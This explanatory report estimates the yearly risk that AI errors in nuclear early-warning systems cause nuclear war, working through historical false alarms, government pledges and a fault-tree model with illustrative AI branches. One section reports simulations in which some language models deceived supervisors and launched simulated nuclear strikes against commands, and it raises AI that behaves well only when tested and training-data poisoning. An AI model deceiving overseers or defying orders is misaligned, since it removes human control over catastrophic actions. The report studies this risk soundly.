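# Estimating the probability of nuclear catastrophe from AI failures in early-warning systems

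## How could an AI failure in a nuclear warning system lead to war?

A nuclear early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and staff that detect a missile attack and report it to a country's leaders. It is one part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the wider system through which leaders receive warning, decide what to do and send orders to nuclear forces. Warning systems have mistaken harmless events for attacks several times since 1960, but no false alarm has yet led to a launch. If a leader believed a false alarm and launched nuclear weapons, that would start an inadvertent nuclear war, meaning one begun by a state that wrongly believes it is already under nuclear attack.

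AI is a possible new source of false reports. Analysts who try to quantify the danger usually estimate the yearly probability that an AI error, or deliberately harmful behaviour by an AI, would lead to nuclear catastrophe, defined here as nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people. Because no such catastrophe has happened, they can't calculate this probability from past cases, so they estimate it from the steps between a faulty report and a launch.

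### From sensor to president

Outsiders know the US warning chain best, though mostly from Cold War records, and current procedures may differ in name and detail. Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile within a minute or so. Their data go to the warning centre of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command, and to other command posts, including the Pentagon's. When sensor data suggest a possible threat, duty officers at these posts compare data on a routine call known as a missile display conference. They nearly always conclude that the cause was a test, a space launch or a sensor fault.

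If they cannot dismiss it, they convene a threat assessment conference with senior commanders. At this stage, bomber crews may start their engines and airborne command posts may take off as a precaution. The final stage is a missile attack conference, where the president hears the assessment and the options, then decides whether to launch or wait. The published Cold War record contains no missile attack conference. Counts for 1977 to 1983 show far fewer conferences at each successive level, and estimates of the yearly risk rely heavily on these counts.

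Officers look for agreement between satellites, which measure heat, and ground radars, which measure reflected radio waves. A fault or natural phenomenon that causes a false alarm in one kind of sensor should not affect the other. For example, sunlight on high cloud can resemble a missile plume to an infrared detector, but it produces no radar track. The check takes time because a radar cannot track a missile until it climbs above the horizon, minutes after the satellite's first report.

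Leaders have little time to decide because of a policy option called launch on warning, which means firing one's own missiles after sensors report an attack but before the first warheads land. The option is attractive for missiles in fixed silos, since an attacker knows where they are and a leader who waits may lose them. Submarines at sea do not create the same pressure because they can wait. A missile from Russia needs roughly 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may need half that or less. Detection and conference calls use up the first part of that interval, and transmitting and carrying out an order uses up the last. The time left in between is the president's decision time, which the usual unclassified estimate puts at about ten minutes, and sometimes much less. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a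 retired US Air Force lieutenant general, counts launch on warning among the cases where the time to deliberate shrinks to minutes, and notes that leaders in other scenarios may have days or weeks.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979 a training scenario ran on a live NORAD computer, and displays at several command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Interceptors took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without the president. The alarm ended at the threat assessment conference, after officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, none of which had detected a launch.

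In June 1980 a faulty computer chip at NORAD put false missile counts on displays at other command posts, and bomber crews started their engines. The alarm went no further than a threat assessment conference because the counts made no sense and the sensors had detected nothing.

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Oko satellite system reported five US missiles in flight, apparently because of sunlight reflected from clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, judged the alarm false and reported it as such, so it went no further than this first human assessment. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites the case as an example of what can happen when states rely on partly automated systems that are immature or poorly tested.

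On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian scientific rocket might be a submarine-launched missile. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin and activated the briefcase he could use to authorise a launch. The alert went no further once tracking showed the rocket heading away from Russia. Historians disagree about how close Yeltsin came to a real decision about launching.

In the two American cases and in Petrov's, people stopped the alarm by relying on something other than the failed component. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin uses the 1979 case to argue that an AI would probably have done worse. A realistic training tape reproduces all the sensor data of a real attack, so an AI integrating those data would "almost certainly" have reported one, and recognising the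 mistake required somebody who could look outside the data.

Lin's conclusion depends on where the AI is in the warning chain. In 1979, the officers checked with the sensor sites. A program would have had the contradicting evidence only if it received data directly from those sites, rather than only from the contaminated computer. An estimate therefore depends on the AI's position in the chain as well as the AI's accuracy.

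Suppose an AI program merges satellite and radar data into a single assessment and wrongly reports an attack with high confidence. Officers in the first conference compare their displays, but every display now draws on the program's output, so agreement between displays is not evidence that the attack is real. When one fault defeats several safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure, the safeguards' failure probabilities cannot simply be multiplied. The warning moves up through further conferences, and the president receives a confident assessment from staff who may over-trust the program and have no time to check how it reached its result. The president orders a launch. This could happen even under the official policy that a human must make the final decision.

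### Where states use AI, and where they only discuss it

Lin observed in 2025 that nobody outside government knows how any given country uses AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command. This is still broadly true in late 2026, and most claims about deployment are inferences.

The United States has disclosed the most. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes its existing early-warning systems as semi-automated in how they detect and track possible launches, and treats AI as a possible aid to staff in processing, verifying and presenting the information. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI and machine learning to speed up decision-making, and that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". A 2022 Pentagon strategy, Joint All-Domain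 Command and Control, sets out how to link sensors and commanders across the armed forces. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that AI is central to the stage of that strategy in which commanders "make sense" of incoming data, and that one of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It is plausible to infer from these official plans that an AI will one day classify missile launches for NORAD, but the plans do not state this.

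There is less public evidence for Russia and China. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, asserts that the US, Chinese and Russian militaries are all "racing" to put AI tools into nuclear command and control. Shanahan, writing a year earlier, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures. They may disagree partly because they wrote at different times and partly because they use different definitions. Kimball means tools that process information faster, and Shanahan would count many of those as part of neighbouring systems, where he thinks integration is "all but certain". But Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, names no system in the short editorial, so it is weak evidence that AI is used in the warning chain itself.

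Russia has a history of automation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, treat the Soviet "dead hand", a system for retaliating after a strike on the leadership, as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suspect that weaker states losing ground might find the idea appealing. The dead hand predates modern AI and is weak evidence about Russian warning software today. On China, Su and colleagues cite Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai scholar, who worries that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would leave leaders doubting its output in an emergency, but this concern does not show that China has deployed such AI. The United Kingdom has pledged to keep political control of its weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which leaves open the possibility that it uses AI in them. France, India and Pakistan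 have issued statements about human control without disclosing whether they use AI in their warning systems.

States have a reason to give AI a larger role in early warning, because faster processing could detect an attack sooner and leave leaders more of the few minutes they have to respond. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast with two former US officials, Chris McGuire calls "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) "profoundly wrong" and expects AI to be hugely beneficial to early warning. He would keep AI out of the decision to use a weapon. Pranay Vaddi also sees a benefit in earlier detection but expects AI to create new ways for the system to fail.

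### What governments have promised

Most official promises draw the line roughly where McGuire does. The table is based on the collection in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. The right-hand column is an interpretation of the promises' wording.

| Who and when | What stays under human control | Does the wording reach warning? |
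|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, June 2022 | Political control of its nuclear weapons | No |
| United States, United Kingdom and France, August 2022 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on use | Yes, through "informing" |
| United States and China, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US Congress, defence act for fiscal year 2025 | Human action in carrying out the president's decisions | Not in this clause |
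| China, November 2025 | Relevant weapons systems, with humans ultimately responsible | Unclear |
| India, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | No |
| United States, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions | Yes, through "informing" |
| Russia, 2026 | A decisive role for human judgement in the nuclear field | Unclear |

The best known of these promises is the one Presidents Biden and Xi made in November 2024. Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, declines to call it an agreement because the two governments put the same sentence into their separate accounts of a meeting. The promise covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information on which a leader would decide. The American formula is broader, but it only requires a human somewhere in the process of informing the president, so an officer who passes on an AI's assessment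 might satisfy it. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or guidelines behind any of the promises. The fiscal 2025 act declares it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in executing a presidential order, but this policy doesn't cover warning either.

Later diplomacy has added little that an analyst could use. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which the three presidents released in Shenzhen on 19 November, commits them to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI. A day later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, relies on his account and quotes no agreed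 text. A United Nations resolution of December 2025 called for exclusive human control of nuclear command systems. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that no nuclear-armed state supported it, but the outlet is a weak source and the claim needs checking against the UN's voting record.

### Malfunction, misalignment and interference

An AI in the warning chain could produce a false report for different reasons. One is a malfunction, which is an error with no harmful aim behind it. For example, a classifier that labels sunlit cloud as a missile plume would repeat the Oko error of 1983. Engineers can test for such errors, but Su and colleagues report a common concern that there have been too few nuclear crises to train an AI on, and the same shortage makes realistic tests hard to design.

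Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and operators did not intend. The nearest experimental example comes from simulations described by Fujimoto and Benz, in which Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models. Some of the models deceived their supervisors without being told to and launched simulated nuclear strikes against direct commands. They were playing a role in a text exercise that gave them the power to launch. No warning system gives an AI that power, so the result shows that such behaviour can occur, but not how often it would occur in a radar network. The equivalent in a warning system would be an AI that knowingly reported missiles that were not there. An AI capable of such malicious behaviour (deliberately giving false or harmful output) might also behave well whenever it was tested.

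An adversary could cause a failure deliberately. Su and colleagues give the example of corrupting the data on which an AI trains, which skews its later outputs while its opacity hides the cause. A nuclear rival has good reason to hide a real attack from the other side's sensors but very little reason to fake one, since the retaliation would land on its own territory. That risk would not restrain a terrorist group or a third state. An adversary can also choose when to interfere, and would presumably choose a crisis, when leaders are most ready to believe a warning.

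### Rates, probabilities and what an estimate has to specify

Estimates come as annual rates or annual probabilities, and the two are easy to confuse. An annual rate is the expected number of events per year, and it can exceed one: a sensor might produce 50 false detections a year. An annual probability is the chance of at least one event in the year and cannot exceed one. If events occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of at least one in t years is

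P = 1 − e^(−λt)

At an illustrative rate of 0.01 events a year, or one per century on average, the probability of at least one event in a single year is 1 − e^(−0.01), or 0.00995, which is nearly the same as the rate. Over 50 years, the probability is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%, whereas adding up the yearly figures would give about 50%. These calculations assume a constant rate, which is a strong assumption for nuclear war because a false alarm in a crisis is far more dangerous than the same alarm in a quiet year.

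Readers can't interpret a figure such as "0.1% a year" without knowing what it covers. An estimate might cover one American program that merges sensor data, or every AI system in all nine nuclear-armed states. It might include only formal NC3 systems, or also the systems around them. That boundary is hard to draw. Shanahan counts more than 100 separate NC3 systems in the US Air Force alone, and warns that AI in ordinary intelligence work could shape nuclear decisions without the leaders knowing. Lin describes a case outside NC3 in which an AI with authority to launch non-nuclear attacks disables satellites that also serve the other side's nuclear forces.

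Forecasters also need to specify the kind of failure, because a figure for malfunctions leaves out sabotage and deliberate deception, and a figure for false alarms leaves out attacks that an AI fails to report. They need to specify the end point as well. A threat assessment conference, a launch, a single detonation and 10 million deaths are separate events, each rarer than the one before, so a model that stops at launch will give a higher probability than one that continues to the deaths. Finally, they need to specify the period, because circumstances may change. As of 2026, no government has confirmed that an AI classifies missile launches, but Shanahan thinks AI is likely to have entered NC3 systems by the 2030s.

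## How is the yearly risk from false alarms estimated without AI?

The most detailed public estimate of the risk from ordinary false alarms comes from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates how often the United States or Russia would launch nuclear missiles after mistaking some event for an attack by the other country. The model doesn't include AI, but anyone adding AI would first need a model of these steps, because an AI's false report would go through the same conferences that assess other alarms and reach the same leaders.

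The model estimates only the probability of a launch. To get the probability of nuclear catastrophe, an analyst has to multiply that by the chance that the resulting war is deadly enough to count as a catastrophe.

### The fault tree

A fault tree works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The accident at the top of this one is a launch in response to mistaken signs of attack. A launch during a US-Russian crisis and a launch at a time of low tension are the two inputs directly below it, joined by an OR gate, which means that either one is enough.

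A launch in calm times and a launch in a crisis each have an AND gate below them, so each happens only if all of its inputs occur. A launch in calm times requires a false alarm to reach a threat assessment conference, officers to promote it to a missile attack conference, and a leader to decide to launch. A launch in a crisis requires the same steps and a crisis under way.

A further OR gate combines the possible sources of alarms. Most are "usual" false alarms of the kind in the Cold War record. A nuclear terrorist attack that looked like the other country's first strike would also count. During a crisis, so would a missile display conference that officers have not resolved by the time leaders must decide. In calm times, such an alarm is assumed to go no further.

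Based on what is known about procedure, Barrett and colleagues assume that in calm times both countries want matching reports from satellites and radars before they consider a launch, while in a crisis one kind of sensor is enough. Bruce Blair, a historian of nuclear command whom they cite, wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two of these could justify a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, intelligence would already point towards an attack, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce such a warning. NORAD also worried about sabotage, so in a crisis it would have treated an unexplained sensor outage as a sign of attack. Barrett and colleagues regard an unresolved display conference as similar to an outage.

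*False Alarms, True Dangers*, Barrett's 2016 paper for the RAND Corporation, redraws the tree with plainer labels and gives a fictional example of how an alarm might stay unresolved. The only Russian satellite in position detects flares near American missile fields, and then orbital debris destroys the satellite. Operators have one detection, one outage, and little time to decide what to tell their leaders. Barrett also points out that requiring two kinds of sensor to agree doesn't stop every false alarm. The faulty chip of 1980, for example, caused one without any sensor giving a false reading.

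### Adding and multiplying rates

Barrett and colleagues treat false alarms as a Poisson process, meaning that alarms arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate. At an OR gate, the rates of the different kinds of alarm add up. At an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the rate of alarms by the probability of each further condition. For the whole tree this gives

λ = Σ λᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …

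where λᵢ is the annual rate of one kind of false alarm and the p's are the probabilities of the conditions that would turn it into a launch. The formula given earlier, 1 − e^(−λt), then converts the total rate into a probability.

Suppose satellite faults cause three serious alarms a year and computer faults cause one, for a total of four. If officers promote one alarm in 100 to a missile attack conference, and leaders launch in one of every ten conferences, the launch rate is 4 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.004 a year.

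Each probability must be conditional on the steps before it. For example, the chance that a leader launches should be estimated only for alarms that officers have already judged serious enough to wake the president. That chance may be much higher for an alarm caused by a common-cause failure than for an average alarm.

### What went into the model

The model uses alarm counts, and the only public ones are American and cover 1977 to 1983. Barrett and colleagues applied them to both countries. For the probability of a crisis, they relied on Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineering professor who had published an estimate of the risk of nuclear war in 2008. For timing, they used models from the 1980s, chiefly one by Michael Wallace and colleagues. In the table, a "triangular" distribution is one defined by its lowest, most likely and highest values.

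| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conferences per country per year | 43, 70, 78, 149, 186, 218 or 255, equally likely | US counts, 1977–1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences per country per year | Zero (probability 4/7) or two (3/7) | US counts, 1977–1983 |
| Yearly probability of a US-Russian crisis | Triangular (0, 0.02, 0.06) | None, one or three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
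| Mean time to resolve a display conference | Triangular (1, 3.5, 6) minutes | 1980s models |
| Decision time in a crisis, land-based missile | Most likely 16 minutes for Russia, 20 for the US | Wallace and colleagues |
| Decision time in a crisis, submarine missile nearby | Most likely zero for Russia, about 3 minutes for the US | Wallace and colleagues |

The most likely crisis probability is 0.02 a year, based on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 being the only real case in 50 years. The average of the triangular distribution is a little higher, about 0.027. With crises lasting three weeks on average, the two countries would spend about 14 hours of an average year in crisis.

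Because most of these inputs are uncertain, the software ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing a new value for every input on each run, and collected the answers into a distribution.

### Alarms that outlast the decision time

Officers resolve most display conferences within minutes. Barrett and colleagues assume that resolution times follow an exponential distribution with mean y. If leaders have w minutes to decide, the probability that an alarm is still unresolved when the time runs out is

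P(unresolved) = e^(−w/y)

If alarms take, for example, 3.5 minutes to resolve on average, about 1% would remain unresolved with 16 minutes to decide, about 40% with 3.25 minutes, and 100% with no time. This is why the paper considers keeping missile submarines far from the other country's coast.

American counts of display conferences average 143 a year. At that rate, each country would have about eight during a three-week crisis. If the apparent threat came from a submarine close to Russia, nearly all of the Russian conferences would last longer than Russia's leaders had to decide how to respond.

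The exponential assumption is convenient but, according to the paper, needs checking against data. It implies that an alarm that has already gone unresolved for ten minutes is as likely to be resolved in the next minute as a new one. In practice, alarms that last ten minutes are probably the hard ones, and if so, the formula understates how many would persist.

The treatment of crises may cause an error in the other direction. Multiplying an alarm rate by the share of time spent in crisis gives an expected number of launches. If a single crisis produced five alarms that would each have led to a launch, this method would count five launches, although only one war could start. This makes no difference for rare events spread evenly over time, but alarms cluster in a crisis.

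### Probabilities for events nobody has seen

No leader has ever launched nuclear weapons in response to a false alarm, so there is no frequency to use for that step. Barrett and colleagues used Bayesian statistics instead. They began with a uniform prior, which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, and updated it on the n occasions when a launch could have happened but did not. If the true probability is p, the chance of seeing no launch on n occasions is (1 − p)^n. Rescaled so that the total is one, this gives the distribution

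f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)^n

with a mean of 1/(n + 2). With no cases at all the mean is 1/2. One case without a launch brings it down to 1/3, and ten cases bring it down to 1/12.

The choice of n therefore matters a great deal. The online *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks"* (2013) sets n = 1 for calm times, counting the Norwegian rocket of 1995 as the one occasion when a leader considered launching on a false alarm. The mean probability of launch is then 1/3. For a crisis, it finds no applicable case and sets n = 0, so the mean is 1/2.

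These are high probabilities for a decision that no leader has ever made, and they come mostly from the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, would give 1/4 instead of 1/3 for calm times. According to the paper, the method's weakness is most obvious at this step, and the method is better at producing a range than a best estimate. Oddly, an analyst who excluded the 1995 incident, doubting that Yeltsin came close to a real decision, would have to set n = 0, which would raise the estimated chance of a launch in calm times from 1/3 to 1/2.

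The model uses the same formula for the chance that officers promote a threat assessment conference to a missile attack conference, with n as the number of threat assessment conferences it generates for the years since 1975. An illustrative calculation uses single average values. The American counts average 0.86 threat assessment conferences a year, so two countries would have about 1.7 a year, or 63 in 37 years. If officers promoted none of them, the mean probability of promotion is 1/65. Multiplying 1.7 by 1/65 and then by 1/3 gives about 0.009 launches a year in calm times.

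Halving the number of alarms in the record hardly changes the result, because the probability of promotion nearly doubles. In this simplified version, the result is close to 1/37 times 1/3 whatever the alarm rate. The two effects cancel less completely in the full model, which also has a crisis branch and draws its inputs from distributions. Even so, the estimate for calm times depends heavily on the length of the record and on the prior, and less than one might expect on how often the sensors go wrong.

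The paper counts the 1995 rocket as the Russian equivalent of a missile attack conference, yet it uses a formula for events that have never happened. Treating the rocket as one promotion in n would double the mean, from 1/(n + 2) to 2/(n + 2).

### The results

Barrett and colleagues ran the model under two assumptions. In their base case, "Danger Calm", leaders could believe a false alarm at any time. In "Safe Calm", they would believe one only during a crisis. The results are annual probabilities of a launch by either country, rounded to one significant figure.

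| Assumption | Median | Mean | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger Calm: launch possible at any time | 0.009 | 0.02 | 0.0002 to 0.07 |
| Safe Calm: launch possible only in a crisis | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of runs produced very high values. A writer who quotes 0.9% a year and another who quotes 2% may both be citing the base case, the first using its median and the second its mean. The mean is the right figure for calculating expected harm because it gives the very high values their full weight. The median is only the value that half the runs exceeded. Neither is very informative without the interval, whose upper end is 350 times its lower end.

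Based on the means, crises account for about half of the base-case risk, although they take up only about 14 hours of an average year. An hour of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as a calm hour. The other half comes from calm times, and it disappears if leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis. The model can't be used to find out whether they would, because the answer is one of its assumptions.

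Nuclear terrorism adds little to the estimate. In the base case, it produces a median of 0.0006 missile attack conferences a year, compared with 0.01 from usual false alarms. The terrorism figure rests on the assumption that terrorists strike at random times, but a group that wanted to start a war might wait for a crisis.

### Checking the model against 37 quiet years

Barrett and colleagues assume that the warning systems and procedures in their model had been in place since about 1975. By 2012 that made 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war. They used this record to calculate a zero-failure bound, the highest failure probability still consistent, at a stated confidence, with having seen no failures. If the yearly probability is u, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − u)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% bound:

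u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 37 the bound is about 0.08, and the common shortcut 3/n gives the same figure. The model's means of 0.01 and 0.02 are well below the bound, so they are consistent with the record.

This test is easy to pass. If the true probability were 0.02 a year, the chance of 37 quiet years would still be 47%, and at 0.009 it would be 72%. A probability of one in a million would also pass. The bound would fall to the model's median only after more than 300 quiet years. The authors expect many readers to find 8% a year too high to be a useful ceiling. The test is also not fully independent of the model, because the absence of missile attack conferences over the same years was already used to estimate the probability of promotion.

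Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, raise a deeper problem with estimating the risk from the absence of a large nuclear war. Such a war would have killed many of the people who now study the record. Those alive to study it are therefore likely to find no such war, whether the risk was low or they were lucky. On this view, the true rate is probably higher than the record suggests, though the argument does not show by how much.

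### The age of the data, and other limits

The alarm counts were about 30 years old when Barrett and colleagues used them, and they are now more than 40. NORAD has not released such figures since the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues assume that alarm rates have stayed roughly the same despite changes in sensors, computers and procedures. They acknowledge that seven years is a small sample even if the rates have not changed, and that Russian rates may differ from American ones.

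They suspect that several inputs are too high. One is the probability of a crisis, which is based mainly on the Cold War. They thought it reasonable to expect fewer crises between the United States and Russia than there had been with the Soviet Union. That was in 2013, before Russia annexed Crimea and later invaded the rest of Ukraine, and few analysts would make the same argument so easily today. The uniform distributions probably inflate some other probabilities. But the model also leaves out many ways a warning system could fail, which would make the total too low. They advise readers to give less weight to specific values than to "ranges and overall trends in results".

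The results above come from a preprint dated 28 June 2013. According to its first page, the final article "differs significantly" and many details of the model moved to the supplement. The inputs in the supplement (the decision times, resolution times and values of n) match those in the preprint. Barrett and colleagues describe the same method in the abstract of the journal article but give no numbers there.

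Two figures in the preprint are hard to reconcile. The median rate of missile attack conferences from usual false alarms is 0.01 a year, and the median probability of launch is 0.009. Together they suggest that nearly every such conference would end in a launch, but the inputs put that chance between a third and a half. The figures would fit if the conference rate were for one country only, but the preprint labels it "overall". These results are worth checking against the journal article before reuse, and the model can be rerun in free software in about a minute.

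### Hellman's 1% a year

Barrett and colleagues compare their base-case median of 0.9% a year with Hellman's estimate that deterrence fails at a rate of about 1% a year. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hellman's figure covers nuclear war from all causes, not just false alarms. If false alarms alone carry a 0.9% yearly risk, the total risk should be well above 1%. The estimates are also not independent, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis probability from Hellman, and in both estimates it depends mostly on the 1962 Cuban missile crisis.

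Hellman's 2008 paper also estimated the narrower risk of a war that grows out of a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. According to Baum and colleagues, he multiplied the rate of events that might set off a crisis (0.06 a year) by the chance that such an event does so (0.33), the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon (0.1 to 0.5) and the chance that this becomes a full-scale war (0.1 to 0.5). The product is between 0.0002 and 0.005 a year. In a later book chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman recalls the lower end for nuclear use as 0.01 instead of 0.1, which would make the bottom of the range ten times lower.

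In that chapter Hellman also replaces the chain with a simpler method, partly because fewer parameters leave less room for error and unconscious bias. He now looks for the right order of magnitude by ruling out the ones on either side. A risk of 10% a year seems too high because the world has survived so long. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, he calculates that at 10% a year the chance of getting through 60 years without a nuclear war would be less than one in 500. A risk of 0.1% a year seems too low to him because it implies that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years. There has been one major crisis in the past 66 years, so he would expect about 15 in 1,000 years, and he doubts that the world would survive them all. That leaves 1% a year, by which he means anything from about 0.3% to 3%.

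The upper limit is sound as far as it goes, since it is another zero-failure bound. The lower limit depends on how dangerous a crisis like Cuba is, and the people who were there disagreed. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. If a major crisis occurs once every 66 years, Kennedy's odds give about 0.5% to 0.8% a year, and Bundy's give 0.015%, far below Hellman's lower limit. These illustrative calculations leave out lesser crises and false alarms in calm times, both of which would add to the total. Hellman reports that most of the roughly 1,000 people he has polled informally agree with his limits, but that shows only that many people find them reasonable.

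### The 2018 model, which gives no number

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett set out in 2018 to cover every route to nuclear war. They divide the total annual rate into two parts:

λ = λ_T × P_T + λ_F × P_F

Here λ_T is the rate of threats that might provoke a deliberate first strike, such as a crisis or a conventional war, and P_T is the chance that such a threat does so. λ_F is the rate at which a state wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack, and P_F is the chance that it then launches. The researchers break these down into 14 scenarios. Six begin with a war or crisis that escalates, and four with a nuclear explosion that is not an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb. The other four are false alarms caused by a military exercise, a harmless event such as a rocket launch, a human mistake or a technical fault.

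The 2013 model groups exercises, rockets, mistakes and faults together as "usual" alarms and leaves out deliberate escalation. Separating the causes is useful because they need different remedies and change at different rates. Baum and colleagues expect technical faults to become rarer as equipment improves, if governments buy it wisely. Exercises tend to become more frequent when tensions are high, which is also when leaders are most likely to misread them.

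To accompany their 2018 model, Baum and colleagues compiled 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, including the Second World War, the one case where nuclear weapons were used. Two of the three researchers, Baum and Barrett, had also published the 2013 estimate. The team did not turn the incidents into a probability, writing that this would "require considerable guesswork" and that the answer would probably be badly wrong. Estimating a probability from these incidents requires judging how close each came to war, and Baum and colleagues found that experts disagreed widely about this. Patricia Lewis and colleagues argued in 2014 that many incidents had come quite close, while Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that none since 1945 had come close.

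## How can an AI component be added to the model?

As of October 2026, searches of the public literature had found no warning-system fault tree or event tree that includes AI failure rates. Governments may have classified ones. The nearest quantitative work addresses other questions. For example, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models AI's effect on the spread of nuclear weapons and assumes an average of one breakout attempt every 20 years.

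An analyst could add AI to Barrett and colleagues' model by treating AI errors as a new source of false alarms, by changing the model's existing inputs, or by multiplying its final result by a factor chosen by judgment. Adding a source of false alarms can only raise the estimated risk, while the other two methods can raise or lower it.

### AI errors as a new source of alarms

An OR gate in the fault tree adds up the alarms from different causes. False reports from an AI would be one more cause:

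λ_total = λ_existing + λ_AI × p₁ × p₂ × …

Here λ_AI is the annual rate of false reports from the AI, and each p is the probability that a later safeguard fails to stop such a report, given that the earlier ones have failed.

The analyst has to decide where the new branch joins the tree. A false alarm from an AI that reads only satellite images would set off a missile display conference, and radar could still contradict it. A false alarm from an AI that merges satellite and radar data would look as if both kinds of sensor had confirmed it, so it might start at a threat assessment conference or higher. The American counts for 1977 to 1983 include only about one threat assessment conference for every 170 display conferences. Two AIs with the same error rate could therefore add very different amounts of risk.

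*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) describes such a branch as an event tree, a diagram that traces a first failure through each safeguard that might stop it. The paper takes the technique from civil nuclear power, where a 1975 study used event trees and fault trees to quantify the risk of reactor accidents.

One example starts with a hallucination, meaning that an AI confidently generates false information, in this case data about a threat. Redundant systems may correct the data automatically. If they don't, human operators may find the error by checking the source data from the early-warning system. If the operators miss it, staff base strike recommendations on the false data. The risk from this initial failure is the probability that every guardrail fails. The analyst then repeats this calculation for other initial failures and adds up the results.

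Saltini and Pan describe the tree in a single paragraph, give no probabilities for its branches, and stop at the strike recommendations. An estimate of launches must also include the chance that a leader acts on the recommendation. Saltini and Pan also acknowledge that these techniques have limits in dealing with human and organisational failures, which is a serious problem here because both the operators' check and the leader's decision depend on people.

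### An illustrative calculation

The probabilities in this example are illustrative. Suppose an AI produces one serious false alert a year, close to the American average of 0.86 threat assessment conferences. Redundant systems miss 5% of these alerts, operators miss 5% of those that get through, and 1% of the alerts that get past both lead to a launch.

| Step | Illustrative probability | Expected number per year |
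|---|---|---|
| AI issues a serious false alert | – | 1 |
| Redundant systems miss it | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Operators miss it | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| The alert leads to a launch | 0.01 | 0.000025 |

The result is 2.5 launches per 100,000 years, 360 times lower than the base-case median of 0.009 a year that Barrett and colleagues estimated for ordinary false alarms. On these numbers, the AI would add almost nothing to the existing risk.

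The 0.01 in the last step covers everything between the operators' mistake and the launch, including any further conferences. If an alert that got past the operators went straight to the president, the comparable figure would be 1/3, the mean for calm times in Barrett and colleagues' model, and the result would be about 33 times higher.

### When one fault defeats both checks

Multiplying 0.05 by 0.05 is correct only if operators are no more likely than usual to miss an error that the redundant systems have missed. Suppose instead that a single fault defeats both checks in 10% of false alerts, while in the other 90% they fail independently as before. The probability that both fail is then

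0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.10225

Multiplying by the 0.01 chance of a launch gives about 0.001 a year, about 41 times the earlier result.

Nearly all of the new figure comes from the shared fault, so better operators would hardly reduce it. If operators missed 0.5% of alerts instead of 5%, the estimate with independent checks would fall tenfold, but the estimate with the shared fault would fall by only 2%. Reducing the shared faults from 10% of alerts to 1% would cut the shared-fault estimate eightfold. A shared fault that defeated both checks in just one alert out of 400 would still double the original estimate.

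Testing each check separately would not reveal the problem. If the shared fault appeared in tests as often as in service, each check would miss 14.5% of false alerts. Multiplying the two miss rates would give a 2.1% chance that both checks miss a false alert, about a fifth of the true 10.2%. If the tests left out the fault, perhaps because nobody had thought of it, each check would appear to miss only 5%, and the estimate would again be 0.25%.

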